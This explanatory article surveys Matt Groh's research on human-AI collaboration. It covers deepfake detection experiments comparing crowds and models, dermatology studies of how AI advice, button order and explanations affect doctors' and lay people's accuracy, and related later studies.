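# Matt Groh on when people and AI judge better together

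## What does Matt Groh argue about people and AI?

Matt Groh uses large online experiments to study how people and artificial intelligence systems perform when they work on the same problem, a field called human–AI collaboration. He finished a doctorate at the MIT Media Lab in 2023 and became an assistant professor at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management the same year, according to the school's *Matthew Groh* page. He runs the university's Human-AI Collaboration Lab, whose guiding question is "How can AI make people better at hard problems?"

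Much of his work is on two such problems, telling real videos from deepfakes and naming the disease in a photograph of someone's skin. A deepfake is a video, recording or image that a neural network has made or altered to look or sound authentic. In his main experiments on both problems, a person gives an answer, sees what a model predicts, and then keeps or changes the answer. A prediction used this way is machine advice, because the person still makes the final judgment.

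In his June 2023 doctoral thesis, *The Science and Art of Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Groh writes that AI appears to surpass human experts at many games and real-world tasks but is prone to "systematic and surprising failures" once in use, whereas people adapt well to new contexts. He asks when, where, why and how a hybrid of the two "surpasses (or fails to surpass)" what either achieves alone. He is looking for the conditions under which a hybrid works, and he expects some hybrids to fail.

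That is his most direct general statement of the question. His answer is more scattered. It comes out in papers with co-authors, in interviews and in course descriptions, and put side by side these amount to four claims (the grouping is an inference from the separate works, not a list of Groh's own):

1. People and models get different cases wrong.
2. Machine advice helps when it is right and harms when it is wrong, unless the person can tell which it is.
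3. The interface and the user's expertise change how much the advice helps or harms.
4. Developers should therefore design and test the person and the model as one unit.

### What counts as doing better

Suppose a person scores 70% on a set of cases when working alone, and a model scores 80%. With the model's advice, the person scores 76%. This is augmentation, because the person judges better with the advice than without it. Automation means using the model's answers without human judgment, and in this example it would score four points higher than the person with advice.

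If the aided person scores 84% instead, the pair has done better than either the person or the model alone. This is called complementarity, and it is much harder to achieve than just improving on the unaided person's score.

Groh's work uses both standards. The lab's guiding question, about making people better, concerns augmentation. The thesis question concerns complementarity, as does his Kellogg course *Human and Machine Intelligence*, where students learn to design "hybrid teams that outperform either humans or machines working alone". The two standards are easy to confuse. When Susie Allen interviewed him about the skin-disease research for *What happens when we give doctors an AI assistant?*, for example, Groh asked, "does a dermatologist plus AI assistance do better or not?" That question doesn't specify the comparison. If it is with the same dermatologist working unaided, a yes establishes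 augmentation, but the model alone might have done better still.

### Why different mistakes leave room for gain

A person can improve on a stronger model only by being right where the model is wrong. Groh thinks this happens often. His most explicit evidence comes from the deepfake experiments in *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021), which found ordinary viewers and the leading detection model "similarly accurate while making different kinds of mistakes".

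Groh offered an explanation in *Are You Better Than a Machine at Spotting a Deepfake?*, an interview with the science journalist Sarah Vitak from his doctoral years. He said that people look for something that deviates from their normal experience of a face. A dark or grainy video already deviates from it, so people have few clues, while the model can still detect the manipulation. Speaking to the Dana Center, a neuroscience and society project, for its *In Conversation*, he pointed to other resources people have, including the part of the brain that seems to specialise in faces and the ability to ask questions about context, such as "Would this public figure say this thing?" A detector that has only learned to find visual traces of face-swapping can't use the answer.

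In a made-up example, a person and a model each answer the same ten yes-or-no questions. The person gets questions 1 to 3 wrong, and the model gets questions 3 and 4 wrong.

| Cases | Person | Model | Who has the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | wrong | right | only the model |
| 3 | wrong | wrong | nobody |
| 4 | right | wrong | only the person |
| 5 to 10 | right | right | both |

The person still scores 70% and the model 80%. Case 3 is the only one they both get wrong, so a perfect referee, who always picked whichever of the two was right, would score 90%. They give the same wrong answer on case 3, so choosing between them can't fix the error, and there is no disagreement to signal it.

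If the model's two mistakes were on cases 2 and 3 instead, its accuracy would still be 80%, but the person would no longer be right anywhere that the model is wrong. Even the best possible referee would then score 80%, the same as the model alone. Judging whether a partnership is worth having therefore requires knowing how much the mistakes overlap, as well as how accurate the person and the model each are. In the deepfake experiments the overlap was small. The model and the crowd mean, which is the average of many people's answers to the same video, were both wrong on only 2 of 50 videos.

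### Knowing whom to trust

There is no referee in practice. There is a person looking at a disagreement, who has to decide whether to give way.

In the ten cases, the disagreements are cases 1, 2 and 4. Let *p* be the chance that the person takes up the model's answer on cases 1 and 2, where the model is right, and let *q* be the chance that the person holds firm on case 4, where it is wrong. Assume the person never changes an answer with which the model agrees. Then the expected score out of ten is

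6 + 2*p* + *q*.

Someone who tosses a coin at every disagreement has *p* and *q* both at one half and scores 7.5, which is augmentation but still worse than the model's 8. To beat the model, the person needs 2*p* + *q* to exceed 2, so someone who takes good advice only half the time can't do it, even by resisting bad advice every time. The 76% in the earlier example results from a *p* of 0.6 and a *q* of 0.4, while the 84% needs about 0.9 and 0.6. The person's and the model's own mistakes are the same in both cases, so the difference between augmentation and complementarity comes entirely from how well the person sorts good advice from bad.

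Groh has voiced the worry behind this algebra, though the algebra is not his. He told Vitak that people do better when the AI is right, and that "when the AI is wrong, people are doing worse." Following machine advice when it is wrong is called automation bias, and experts can do it too. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) cite earlier research to warn that experts may have trouble knowing when to override an algorithm and when to defer to it, particularly where its bias is systematic and unknown to them. The MIT Media Lab's project page for the same research, *Diagnosing Diagnosis in Dermatology*, frames the inquiry around when AI assistance can help physicians and when it may mislead them.

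He made the same point in March 2026 on *Automation, Answers, and Advice* (2026), a podcast from the Kellogg School's magazine, Kellogg Insight. He said that physicians and AI systems both have blind spots, and that he is trying to map both in his current research so that a "complementary system" can get the best of each. He then described two doctors who would waste that opportunity. One always thinks they are right, and loses everything the AI could have added. The other is unsure, and so benefits from the AI but (he seems to mean) does not catch its mistakes. In the ten cases, the first doctor scores 7, the same as a doctor working without the model. The second scores 8, the model's own score, if they are unsure enough to defer every time.

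Telling doctors to be more or less confident therefore wouldn't help much, because more confidence across the board raises *q* and lowers *p*. Information relevant to the particular case would help, and Groh looks for it first in how a system presents its advice.

### The interface and the user

Groh thinks a prediction without an explanation is poor advice. He told Vitak that if a system reports a 2% likelihood that a video is fake, a viewer who suspected a fake has no way to look into the number and may simply go along with it. Two people who disagreed could give each other something to check. One might say that the eyes look wrong, and the other might answer that this person just has brighter green eyes than normal. Groh wanted future systems to explain their predictions so that working with them would be more like that conversation.

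The deepfake experiment didn't test this proposal, because its participants saw only a likelihood. By the arithmetic above, explanations help if people find those for right answers more convincing than those for wrong ones. If a model can explain its mistakes just as fluently, *p* goes up and *q* comes down, and the pair may be no better off.

A second proposal from Groh and colleagues avoids part of that problem. A system could show, next to its prediction, how well people and models each perform on videos of that type, such as blurry ones or ones whose style differs from the model's training data. Viewers could then weigh a track record as well as an argument. They think the approach could work for other classification tasks in which people and models do well on different subtypes. Someone must first identify those subtypes, which is presumably why Groh is now mapping blind spots.

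The dermatology experiment provides firmer evidence that presentation matters. Groh and colleagues found that reversing the order of three buttons changed how physicians used the same AI suggestion and how accurate their leading diagnoses were. The advice also affected specialists and generalists differently. A developer who reports only that AI improves diagnosis by some amount therefore leaves out how that amount depends on the interface and the physician's expertise.

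### Testing the pair

If all this is right, testing the model alone is not enough to decide whether to use it as an adviser. Such a test measures the model's accuracy but not *p* or *q*, which depend on the users, the screen and the setting.

Competitions between models test how the models perform alone. The organisers of the contest behind the leading deepfake detector, which drew 2,116 teams, banned entries with a human in the loop, so the final ranking didn't show how well any of the models would work with a person. In dermatology, Groh and colleagues gave physicians advice from a model that was about equally accurate on light and dark skin, yet the advice widened the difference in generalists' accuracy between the two. The model would have passed a fairness audit if tested alone. Groh and colleagues conclude that what matters is "human–AI testing in the intended use setting".

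The same paper opens with the broadest forecast in Groh's published work on diagnosis. He and his seven co-authors think it unlikely that machine learning will replace doctors, and they expect partnerships built around interfaces made for the specialty. This forecast covers only medicine, and it is the premise of the experiment, not a finding. They also concede that such partnerships "are not guaranteed to be better than either physicians or machines alone". They conclude, more modestly, that well-designed partnerships can make physicians more accurate, which is a claim of augmentation.

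Groh still supports automating some tasks. On the Kellogg Insight podcast, he and two Northwestern colleagues, Brian Uzzi and Julio Ottino, sort the uses of AI into three levels. The most basic is automation, in which AI does things "without any supervision". Groh recommends it for taking notes during a doctor's appointment or for the dull upkeep of old software. The second level is answers, which a person may need to verify, and the podcast places his research on diagnosis at this level. The highest is advice, which the three use to mean help in thinking a problem through. "Machine advice" is a broader term that covers any prediction shown to a human judge. Groh's example of the highest level is a manager who rehearses a painful conversation with an AI coach. He reports that in tests with over a thousand people, such coaching significantly improved their ability to make others feel heard.

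So his argument for partnership applies to hard judgments, where mistakes have serious consequences and somebody has to decide whether to believe the machine. Groh said on the same podcast that he sees many examples of AI systems beating physicians, and his argument doesn't depend on the human being the better judge. But a partnership can outperform the model alone only if case 4 sometimes occurs, where the person is right and the model is wrong. If better models removed every such case, even the most skilful doctor could do no more than match the machine by agreeing with it.

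## How do people and machines differ in spotting deepfakes?

In Groh's deepfake experiments, people were right and the model was wrong on eight of 50 videos, so combining their judgments could improve considerably on the model alone. Individual viewers who saw the model's advice still scored below the model on average, but a crowd of them did better.

### A contest winner and 15,016 people

The model had won the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a 2019 to 2020 contest with $1 million in prize money. The contest's dataset held 23,654 real videos of 960 consenting people and 104,500 deepfakes made from them. The model finds faces in a sample of still frames and classifies them with a neural network. Groh and colleagues report that it was 65% accurate on the contest's 4,000 holdout videos, which competitors could not train on.

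They then built a website, Detect Fakes, where 15,016 people took part in two experiments. The contest clips lasted ten seconds and showed unknown actors saying uncontroversial things in nondescript places. Only the visuals had been manipulated, so viewers had to rely mostly on what they saw.

In the first experiment, 5,524 visitors saw a real video next to its deepfake and tried to pick the fake. Of the 882 who judged at least ten pairs, 82% beat the model's score of 65%. The comparison is weak, however, because choosing between two clips is easier than judging one on its own, and the pairs came from the contest's training videos rather than the holdout set on which the model had scored 65%.

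The second experiment offers a fair comparison between people and machines. It had 9,492 participants, of whom 304 were paid recruits from a nationally representative US panel and the rest had found the website on their own. They watched one video at a time and moved a slider between "100% confidence this is NOT a DeepFake" and 100% confidence that it was. The 50 main videos were a random sample of the holdout set, and the website told participants that half were fake.

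Recruits identified the videos correctly in 66% of attempts. The model got 80% right, and only 13% of the recruits beat it, though its accuracy on the full 4,000 videos was just 65%. The recruits' crowd mean was 76% accurate, since people's errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The crowd mean of the unpaid visitors matched the model at 80%, and reached 86% among visitors who had judged at least ten videos. The paper's description of people and the model as similarly accurate therefore fits the crowd much better than the average recruit, who was 14 points behind the model.

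### Where each goes wrong

People's most common mistake was believing a deepfake was real. Recruited participants recognised 57% of the deepfakes, while the model recognised 84%. They did about equally well on real videos, with participants recognising 75% and the model 76%.

The per-video results show that the model gave a wrong answer on only three of the ten videos it missed. On the other seven it returned a likelihood of 50%, which counts as a miss because it favours neither answer. The recruited crowd was right on eight of the ten videos the model missed. The crowd missed 12 videos, and the model was right on ten of those. Someone who always chose the correct answer when the two differed would have scored 96%.

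Groh and colleagues labelled the videos by hand to see which kinds were hard to judge. When two people were in shot, the model's accuracy on real videos fell by about 22 points, while recruits did slightly better than usual. The model's drop could be chance, since seven features were tested at once. On the 14 grainy, blurry or dark videos, the model and the visitors' crowd were each right on ten and the recruited crowd on eight, so the model's advantage is slight. *Deepfake detection* (2020), an earlier comparison on videos from the same contest, found that two other algorithms struggled with deepfakes that people found very easy to spot.

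The model did worst on videos from outside the contest. The researchers had added two real videos and two deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un. The model gave the Putin deepfake an 8% chance of being fake and the Kim deepfake 2%. It gave 1% to a clip in which a man's face visibly morphs, which the researchers had included only to check that participants were paying attention. Most recruits beat the model on the leaders' videos. Groh and colleagues suggest that viewers may have used context, such as whether these men speak English. They also suspect that the model failed because it had trained on swapped faces, whereas the leaders' deepfakes altered the lips to match new speech.

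To test how much ordinary people rely on specialised face processing to spot deepfakes, Groh and colleagues disrupted it. They showed some videos upside down, some with the two halves of the face misaligned, and some with a black strip over the eyes. Recruits' accuracy fell from a baseline of about 65% by roughly four percentage points for inversion, six for misalignment and four for the strip. The model's accuracy fell by 12 points on inverted videos, but misalignment and the strip had no measurable effect on it.

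People therefore seem to use something about the whole face that the model does not. This is only a partial explanation, because recruits' accuracy stayed around 60%, well above guessing, even with the faces disrupted. They must also rely heavily on other cues.

### What the advice did

Participants in the second experiment could move the slider again after seeing the model's prediction, but they changed their answer in only 24% of trials. The median recruited participant spent three seconds on the decision.

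Even so, recruits' accuracy rose from 66% to 73%. This is augmentation but not complementarity, because anyone who had copied the model's answers would have scored 80%.

Groh and colleagues nevertheless state in the published abstract that participants with the model's prediction are "more accurate than either alone". Their evidence is a different measurement, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A detector that outputs a likelihood needs a cutoff above which a video counts as fake. Lowering the cutoff catches more fakes but also flags more real videos. The ROC curve plots the share of fakes caught against the share of real videos wrongly flagged at every possible cutoff.

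A higher curve is better. The area under it (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen fake is rated more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen real video, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.957 and the recruited crowd's was 0.936, but which was better depended on how many false alarms one would accept. The curve for the crowd mean after advice was above both.

That is complementarity achieved by a crowd. The sentence in the abstract that begins with "Together" is true if it means the participants' averaged answers, but not if it means the average participant. A content moderator judging a suspicious clip alone has no other answers to average, and should expect a result closer to the 73%.

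*Diverse Misinformation* (2022) compares accuracy figures from different sets of videos. It lists 66% for people, 65% for the model and 73% for people with the model's help, and concludes that cooperation gives the best accuracy. The 65% is the model's score on all 4,000 videos, while the 73% comes from the 50 videos on which the model alone scored 80%.

### When does advice pay?

On the 40 videos that the model got right, its prediction made participants 10.4 points more accurate on average. On the ten where it was wrong or undecided, they became 2.7 points less accurate. Over all 50 videos the average change is

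(40 × 10.4 − 10 × 2.7) / 50 ≈ +7.8 points,

which is close to the seven-point rise in the recruits' accuracy.

The same two rates give a break-even point, though Groh and colleagues do not calculate one. If the model is right on a share *a* of videos, its advice helps overall when 10.4*a* is greater than 2.7(1 − *a*), or when *a* is above about 21%. Taken literally, this means a model would be worth consulting even if it were wrong on three videos out of four, which would make it less accurate than random guessing.

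The average loss of 2.7 points is small because seven of the ten predictions behind it were 50%, which gives a viewer no answer to follow. A prediction that favored the wrong answer could reduce accuracy much more. On one very blurry deepfake that the model classified as real, participants became 18 points less accurate.

The model was confident and wrong about the deepfakes of Kim and Putin, which Groh and colleagues kept out of the overall figures. After participants saw its predictions, the share who identified the deepfake correctly fell from 56% to 34% for Kim and from 70% to 55% for Putin, an average loss of 18.5 points. Using that loss instead of 2.7 points raises the break-even point from 21% to 64%, almost exactly the model's accuracy on the full 4,000 videos. Two deepfakes are far too few to estimate a real threshold, but they show that the 21% figure is specific to one set of videos.

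Both parts of the calculation can go wrong on unfamiliar material, because the model is right less often and its errors can be more confident. A newsroom that adopted the model because of the average gain would have learned very little about its value on a new kind of political fake, which is where it would most want help. (A later reanalysis, *Beyond AI advice* (2026), includes the leaders' videos and puts the model's accuracy on all 54 at 78%, a modest dip that hides how confident the two failures were.)

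### Newer detectors and newer fakes

The findings above concern a detector from 2020. In early 2025, a US judge sent researchers at Northwestern a video of himself chopping wood and asked them to make a deepfake of it. They swapped in the faces of two consenting people, and AI detectors failed to classify the results correctly. The camera moved and zoomed a lot, and the swing of the axe hid part of the face in some frames. Both happen in real home footage but seldom in test sets.

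*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) followed this up by comparing 200 people with 95 detectors. Half the people judged videos from DF40, a standard benchmark in which faces are mostly frontal and easy to see. The other half judged a new collection, for which volunteers had filmed themselves at home doing things like drinking coffee or opening a closet. The average person scored 74% on DF40 and 78% on the home videos, while the average detector scored 61% and 54%.

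Those figures are averages over good and bad research detectors, whereas Groh's model was the best of more than two thousand entries. Pooling narrowed the gap on DF40, where the combined detectors reached 87% and the human crowd 89%. It hardly helped the detectors on the home videos, where they reached 61%, against 93% for the crowd.

People and detectors also tended to make opposite mistakes. In 22 of the 27 cases where the crowd was confidently wrong, it had accepted a deepfake as real. The pooled detectors were confidently wrong about eight videos, all of them real videos that they had flagged as fake. The crowd and the detectors were never confidently wrong about the same video.

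Postiglione and colleagues used this by averaging the crowd's answer with the detectors' answer, without either influencing the other, which is called independent aggregation. On DF40 the combination scored 94%, better than either side alone. On the home videos it scored 92.4%, no better than the crowd's 92.8%, because the detectors were close to guessing, even though the two sides made different mistakes. It did remove the last of the confident errors.

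In the same experiment, people's average confidence was 87% when they were right about a DF40 video and 74% when they were wrong. The detectors' average confidence was 85% when they were right and 81% when they were wrong, so a detector's confidence gives a viewer very little help in deciding whether to believe it.

This appears to conflict with Groh's result, in which the machine did slightly better than people on poor-quality video. The most likely explanation is that Groh's model had trained on videos from the same contest, including poor-quality ones, while none of the 95 detectors had trained on the home videos. Picture quality and the detectors' familiarity with the videos changed together, and measures of quality explained only a small part of the variation in accuracy.

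Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, come close to separating the two. They showed 1,901 students 70 well-lit videos from the same contest that Groh used, and tested detectors that had not been trained on the contest's data. The students scored 63%, close to the score of Groh's recruits. The better detector scored 49% and labelled 86% of the real videos as fake.

| Videos | Average person | Detector | Had it trained on similar videos? |
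|---|---|---|---|
| 50 from the contest | 66% | 80% (contest winner) | yes |
| 70 from the contest | 63% | 49% (better of two) | no |
| DF40 benchmark | 74% | 61% (average of 95) | about a third had |
| Home videos | 78% | 54% (average of 95) | no |

People's performance varies less from row to row than the detectors' does. The pattern is more extreme for fake speech. In *Warning*, a study that used Groh's crowd-averaging method, detectors separated real from fake recordings perfectly on familiar material. On unfamiliar material, their AUC fell to about 0.25, far worse than guessing. Individual listeners scored about 0.75.

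People are not better than machines at spotting deepfakes in general. On still pictures of faces, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found that the better algorithm scored 97% and people scored 49%. Co-author Brian Cahill suggests in the University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* (2026) that the results differ for video because it has "more cues" and is "a richer context".

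The human advantage on video may not last either. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), from November, asked 225 students and AI specialists to label 22 clips. They caught only 44.5% of the AI-manipulated ones. On a measure that weighs real and fake clips equally, people scored 0.545 and a detector called D3 scored 0.642, though several other detectors did worse than people. The human score is rough because there were so few clips, but it is hard to reconcile with a lasting human advantage.

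### Sound, picture and suspicion

Most of the contest clips tested whether people could spot visual signs of manipulation. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments with 2,215 participants to find out what else people rely on, reported in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*. In the first, people judged real and fabricated speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump in different formats. They were right 57% of the time from a transcript, 64% from silent video, 81% from sound alone and 86% from video with sound.

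The words themselves did little to help people spot deepfakes. This is some evidence that viewers caught the Putin and Kim deepfakes by how the men looked and sounded, rather than by considering what they would say. It also means the human advantage depends on voices remaining hard to fake. In the second experiment, people recognised 83% of the Biden and Trump deepfakes that used a voice actor, but only 72% of those that used a synthetic voice.

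People also notice fewer deepfakes when they haven't been told to look for them. In the last experiment, the researchers asked participants only what came to mind, and participants voiced suspicion about 32% of the deepfake videos with sound and 6% of the real ones. Participants in *Diverse Misinformation*, who also weren't looking for fakes, were 51% accurate. The scores in the table come from people who knew they were looking for deepfakes, so those scores overstate what someone scrolling through a feed would notice.

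### Can people get better?

Participants in Groh's contest experiments did not become more accurate with practice. Recruited participants only became more likely to call any video a deepfake, which made them better at identifying fakes and worse at identifying real videos.

Direct teaching has since worked better, at least for still images. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that Groh and his co-authors ran with 32 US government analysts in 2024. Each analyst judged 40 images, took a half-hour training session, and then judged 40 more. A second group saw the two sets in the opposite order, so the researchers could compare accuracy on the same images with and without the training. The session covered 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones, and pointed out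 flaws such as merged objects, waxy skin and impossible shadows.

Accuracy rose nine points, from about 73% to 82% (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). Most of the gain came from real photographs, on which the analysts improved by 14 points. The four-point gain on AI-generated images could easily be due to chance. The improvement on real photographs is unusual, because training people to find flaws tends to make them suspicious of everything. Kamali and colleagues cite an earlier programme that improved detection of synthetic faces by nearly 20 points but lowered accuracy on real ones by five.

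Groh, who gave the training, told Kellogg Insight's *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way* (2026) that recognising real images is "actually the hardest thing to do". One flaw can expose a fake, but the only sign that a photograph is real is "the absence of artifacts". The training may have helped because it included real photographs with ordinary blemishes, such as compression marks, which taught analysts not to treat every oddity as proof of a fake. If the skill carried over to video, it would help where detectors raise most of their false alarms.

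That is still a guess, because the researchers did not retest the analysts days or weeks later, and the images came from 2024 generators. Before the session, the analysts had done no better than the general public. They had no detector's prediction to consult, so the trial did not test whether trained people are also better at knowing when to overrule one.

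## When does AI advice help or mislead doctors and patients?

Unlike most viewers of deepfakes, doctors have years of training to check a machine's answer against. In the skin-disease experiment that Groh and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, machine advice made doctors considerably more accurate, and wrong advice reduced their accuracy only slightly. In a later experiment that Groh co-authored, wrong advice misled people without medical training much more often, especially when it came with a fluent explanation.

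### One photograph, one suggestion

The 2024 experiment included 1,118 physicians from 39 countries, among them 389 board-certified dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors. The images came from a set of 364 photographs of 46 skin diseases. About 78% showed one of eight main diseases, including atopic dermatitis (eczema), Lyme disease and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer. The main results cover the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care doctors who passed an attention check and finished ten cases.

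For each photograph, the doctor typed a differential diagnosis, which is a list of possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with up to three entries. The website gave no options to choose from, so guessing would have scored close to zero. If the AI's prediction differed from the doctor's answer, the website showed the prediction as a suggestion. The doctor could make it the first diagnosis, add it to the list or ignore it. The website then showed the correct answer. The instructions warned that the AI was "not perfectly accurate" without giving its accuracy.

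Groh and colleagues randomly assigned each doctor to one of two classifiers. The first was a real neural network that was 47% accurate over the whole set. They made the second by replacing a random 65% of the first one's wrong answers with the right ones, which raised accuracy to 84%. This let them see how doctors would respond to a much more accurate classifier before anyone had built one.

Without advice, dermatologists ranked the correct diagnosis first in 27% of cases of the eight main diseases (their top-1 accuracy). With the real classifier's advice, their accuracy rose to 36%, and primary-care doctors' accuracy rose from 13% to 22%. The enhanced classifier's advice added about eight points more, which put primary-care doctors who received it four points ahead of dermatologists who had no advice.

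The gains were larger when a correct diagnosis anywhere on the doctor's list counted. Dermatologists' accuracy rose from 37% to 60%, and primary-care doctors' from 17% to 47%. Almost none of the gain came from the longer list, because scores fell by only one point when the AI's suggestion replaced the doctor's third diagnosis.

These results all show augmentation, but not necessarily complementarity. The real classifier was right on 56% to 58% of the photographs of the eight main diseases, and a doctor who always put its suggestion first would have scored the same. Groh and colleagues declined to compare the classifier directly with the doctors because it chose among only nine classes, the eight diseases and "other", while the doctors had to consider every skin disease they knew. Copying the classifier would also work far less well in a clinic where most patients had a disease outside those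 eight, because when it answered "other", the website suggested one of the rarer diseases at random.

Pooling doctors' diagnoses also improved accuracy without any AI, as pooling people's judgments had with deepfakes. Across all the photographs, the most common first diagnosis among dermatologists was right 48% of the time, compared with 27% for the average dermatologist.

### What wrong suggestions cost

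When the AI's suggestion was wrong, top-1 accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points for both dermatologists and primary-care doctors, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Doctors replaced a correct first diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of these cases.

That understates how often doctors gave up a correct diagnosis when they had one, because in most cases their first diagnosis was not correct. If dermatologists were right on 27% of these photographs before the advice, as they were overall, a loss of 1.2 points means they gave up about 4% of their correct first diagnoses. The same calculation, which is not in the paper, gives about 9% for primary-care doctors.

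When all three of their own diagnoses were wrong, dermatologists moved a wrong AI suggestion into first place 10% of the time, and primary-care doctors did so 14% of the time. So doctors seem to have been less likely to give up right diagnoses than wrong ones, with a clearer difference among dermatologists than among primary-care doctors. Replacing one wrong diagnosis with another doesn't affect accuracy, but it could change a patient's treatment.

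### Skin tone and button order

Doctors were less accurate on dark skin than on light skin even before they saw any advice. Top-1 accuracy was five percentage points lower for dermatologists and three points lower for primary-care doctors. Some diseases look different on darker skin. For example, the bullseye rash of Lyme disease is typically red or pink on light skin but can appear brown, black or purple on darker skin.

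Groh and colleagues had trained their classifier on diverse photographs to avoid this bias. On the eight main diseases, it was right 58% of the time on dark skin and 56% on light skin. Its advice still widened the primary-care doctors' gap by five points, but the researchers found no significant widening among dermatologists.

Groh and colleagues suggest that the gap may have widened because primary-care doctors know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. Consistent with this, two-thirds of primary-care doctors said their training on darker skin had been insufficient, compared with a third of dermatologists.

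The order of the buttons also mattered. Half the doctors saw "Update my top prediction" above the other two buttons, with "Keep my differential" at the bottom. The other half saw the reverse order. Both groups used the AI's suggestion about equally often, but doctors who saw the reverse order were nine percentage points less likely to put it first and nine points more likely to add it lower in their differential.

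With the reversed buttons, aided top-1 accuracy was 12 points lower for dermatologists and seven points lower for primary-care doctors. For dermatologists, that is more than the nine points they had gained from the real classifier's advice.

The original order encourages doctors to put suggestions first, which helps only when the suggestions are usually better than the doctor's own answer. With a poor classifier, the reversed order might protect doctors from bad suggestions. The effect is also largest when measured by top-1 accuracy, which counts a correct diagnosis listed second as a miss, even though that doctor may still order the right test.

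### Do explanations help?

Groh had hoped that explanations would make AI advice more useful. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of explanation on 623 lay people and 153 primary-care doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026. Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, lists Groh among the authors in its account of the study, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

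Every participant saw the AI's prediction. Some saw only that and a confidence level. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, a few similar photographs, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the classifier's prediction and asked it for reasons, so it explained wrong predictions as well as correct ones.

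The lay people looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two. With the AI's advice, average accuracy rose from 70% to 76%, below the 83% they would have scored by always copying the AI. Nearly all the improvement was on harmless moles, so the advice did more to prevent false alarms than to catch cancer.

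Lay people's accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Type of advice | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

These figures come from the preprint. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a trade report on the published version, gives the same losses for the first and last rows and the same gain for written explanations.

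Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong, explanations still produced the largest average gain in accuracy, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would therefore choose written explanations, even though they do the most harm when the AI is wrong.

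The rates in the table also imply that either of those two types of advice would help lay people on average only if the AI were right more than about 61% to 63% of the time. This estimate is rough because each person saw only two wrong predictions.

The written explanations relied on ambiguous features and seldom described ones that weren't there. In one case, the classifier mistook an irregular but benign mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, so a lay reader had little reason to doubt the conclusion. Xu told Columbia DBMI that fluency can make an answer "feel more reasonable without making it more correct".

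### Are doctors harder to mislead?

The primary-care doctors had a harder task, similar to the one in the 2024 experiment. They typed as many as three diagnoses for each photograph, and the researchers chose cases on which the AI would be right about 79% of the time. The doctors' top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which their first diagnosis was correct, rose from 11.5% to about 33%. Wrong advice had no significant effect on this accuracy, whichever type of explanation came with the advice.

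Written explanations were the least useful type for these doctors. They raised top-1 accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone, though the difference could be due to chance. But they did make doctors' confidence a better guide to whether their diagnoses were right.

In Zewe's MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains the doctors' resistance by saying that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, whereas a lay person may use the AI's explanation to form an opinion. Comparing the experiment's doctors with its lay people cannot establish this, because the two groups had different tasks.

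Xu and colleagues therefore gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, and found that the students deferred to the AI more. But their main measure of deference also counts many people who simply didn't know the answer. It classed people as deferential if they got wrong every case that the AI got wrong. Each doctor saw only two or three such cases, and unaided doctors were right just 11.5% of the time. If they were no better or worse on those cases, about three-quarters of doctors would have got them all wrong even if they had ignored the AI.

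Other research also suggests that medical training does not reliably protect clinicians from bad AI advice. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites a randomised study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw systematically biased AI predictions. Explanations can help experts, though not always. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with plain AI advice and 82.7% when it came with explanations, but 20 did worse with the explanations.

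### Does it matter who answers first?

Half the participants in Xu's experiment gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the other half saw the AI's first. Xu and colleagues write in their abstract that showing the AI's answer first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong, but the results in the body of the preprint are weaker. Deference to the AI rose when its answer came first, most of all among doctors who saw written explanations, but the increases were not statistically significant. Final accuracy was about the same in either order.

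Asking for the doctor's own diagnosis first is still an easy precaution, and Xu and colleagues recommend it. Groh's deepfake and dermatology experiments both asked participants for their own judgment first, so the results may not carry over to products that show the AI's answer as soon as a case opens.

The experiment also complicates the earlier finding on skin tone, because this time the gap in primary-care doctors' accuracy between light and dark skin shrank with advice, from 4.6 points to 2.9. Xu and colleagues think the AI's accuracy explains the different result, and point out that the 84% classifier in 2024 had also narrowed the gap. They suggest that doctors using a less accurate AI accept more of its mistakes on images they find difficult, including images of dark skin. That is plausible, but the narrowing in the new experiment was small enough to be chance.

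### Why the harm varies

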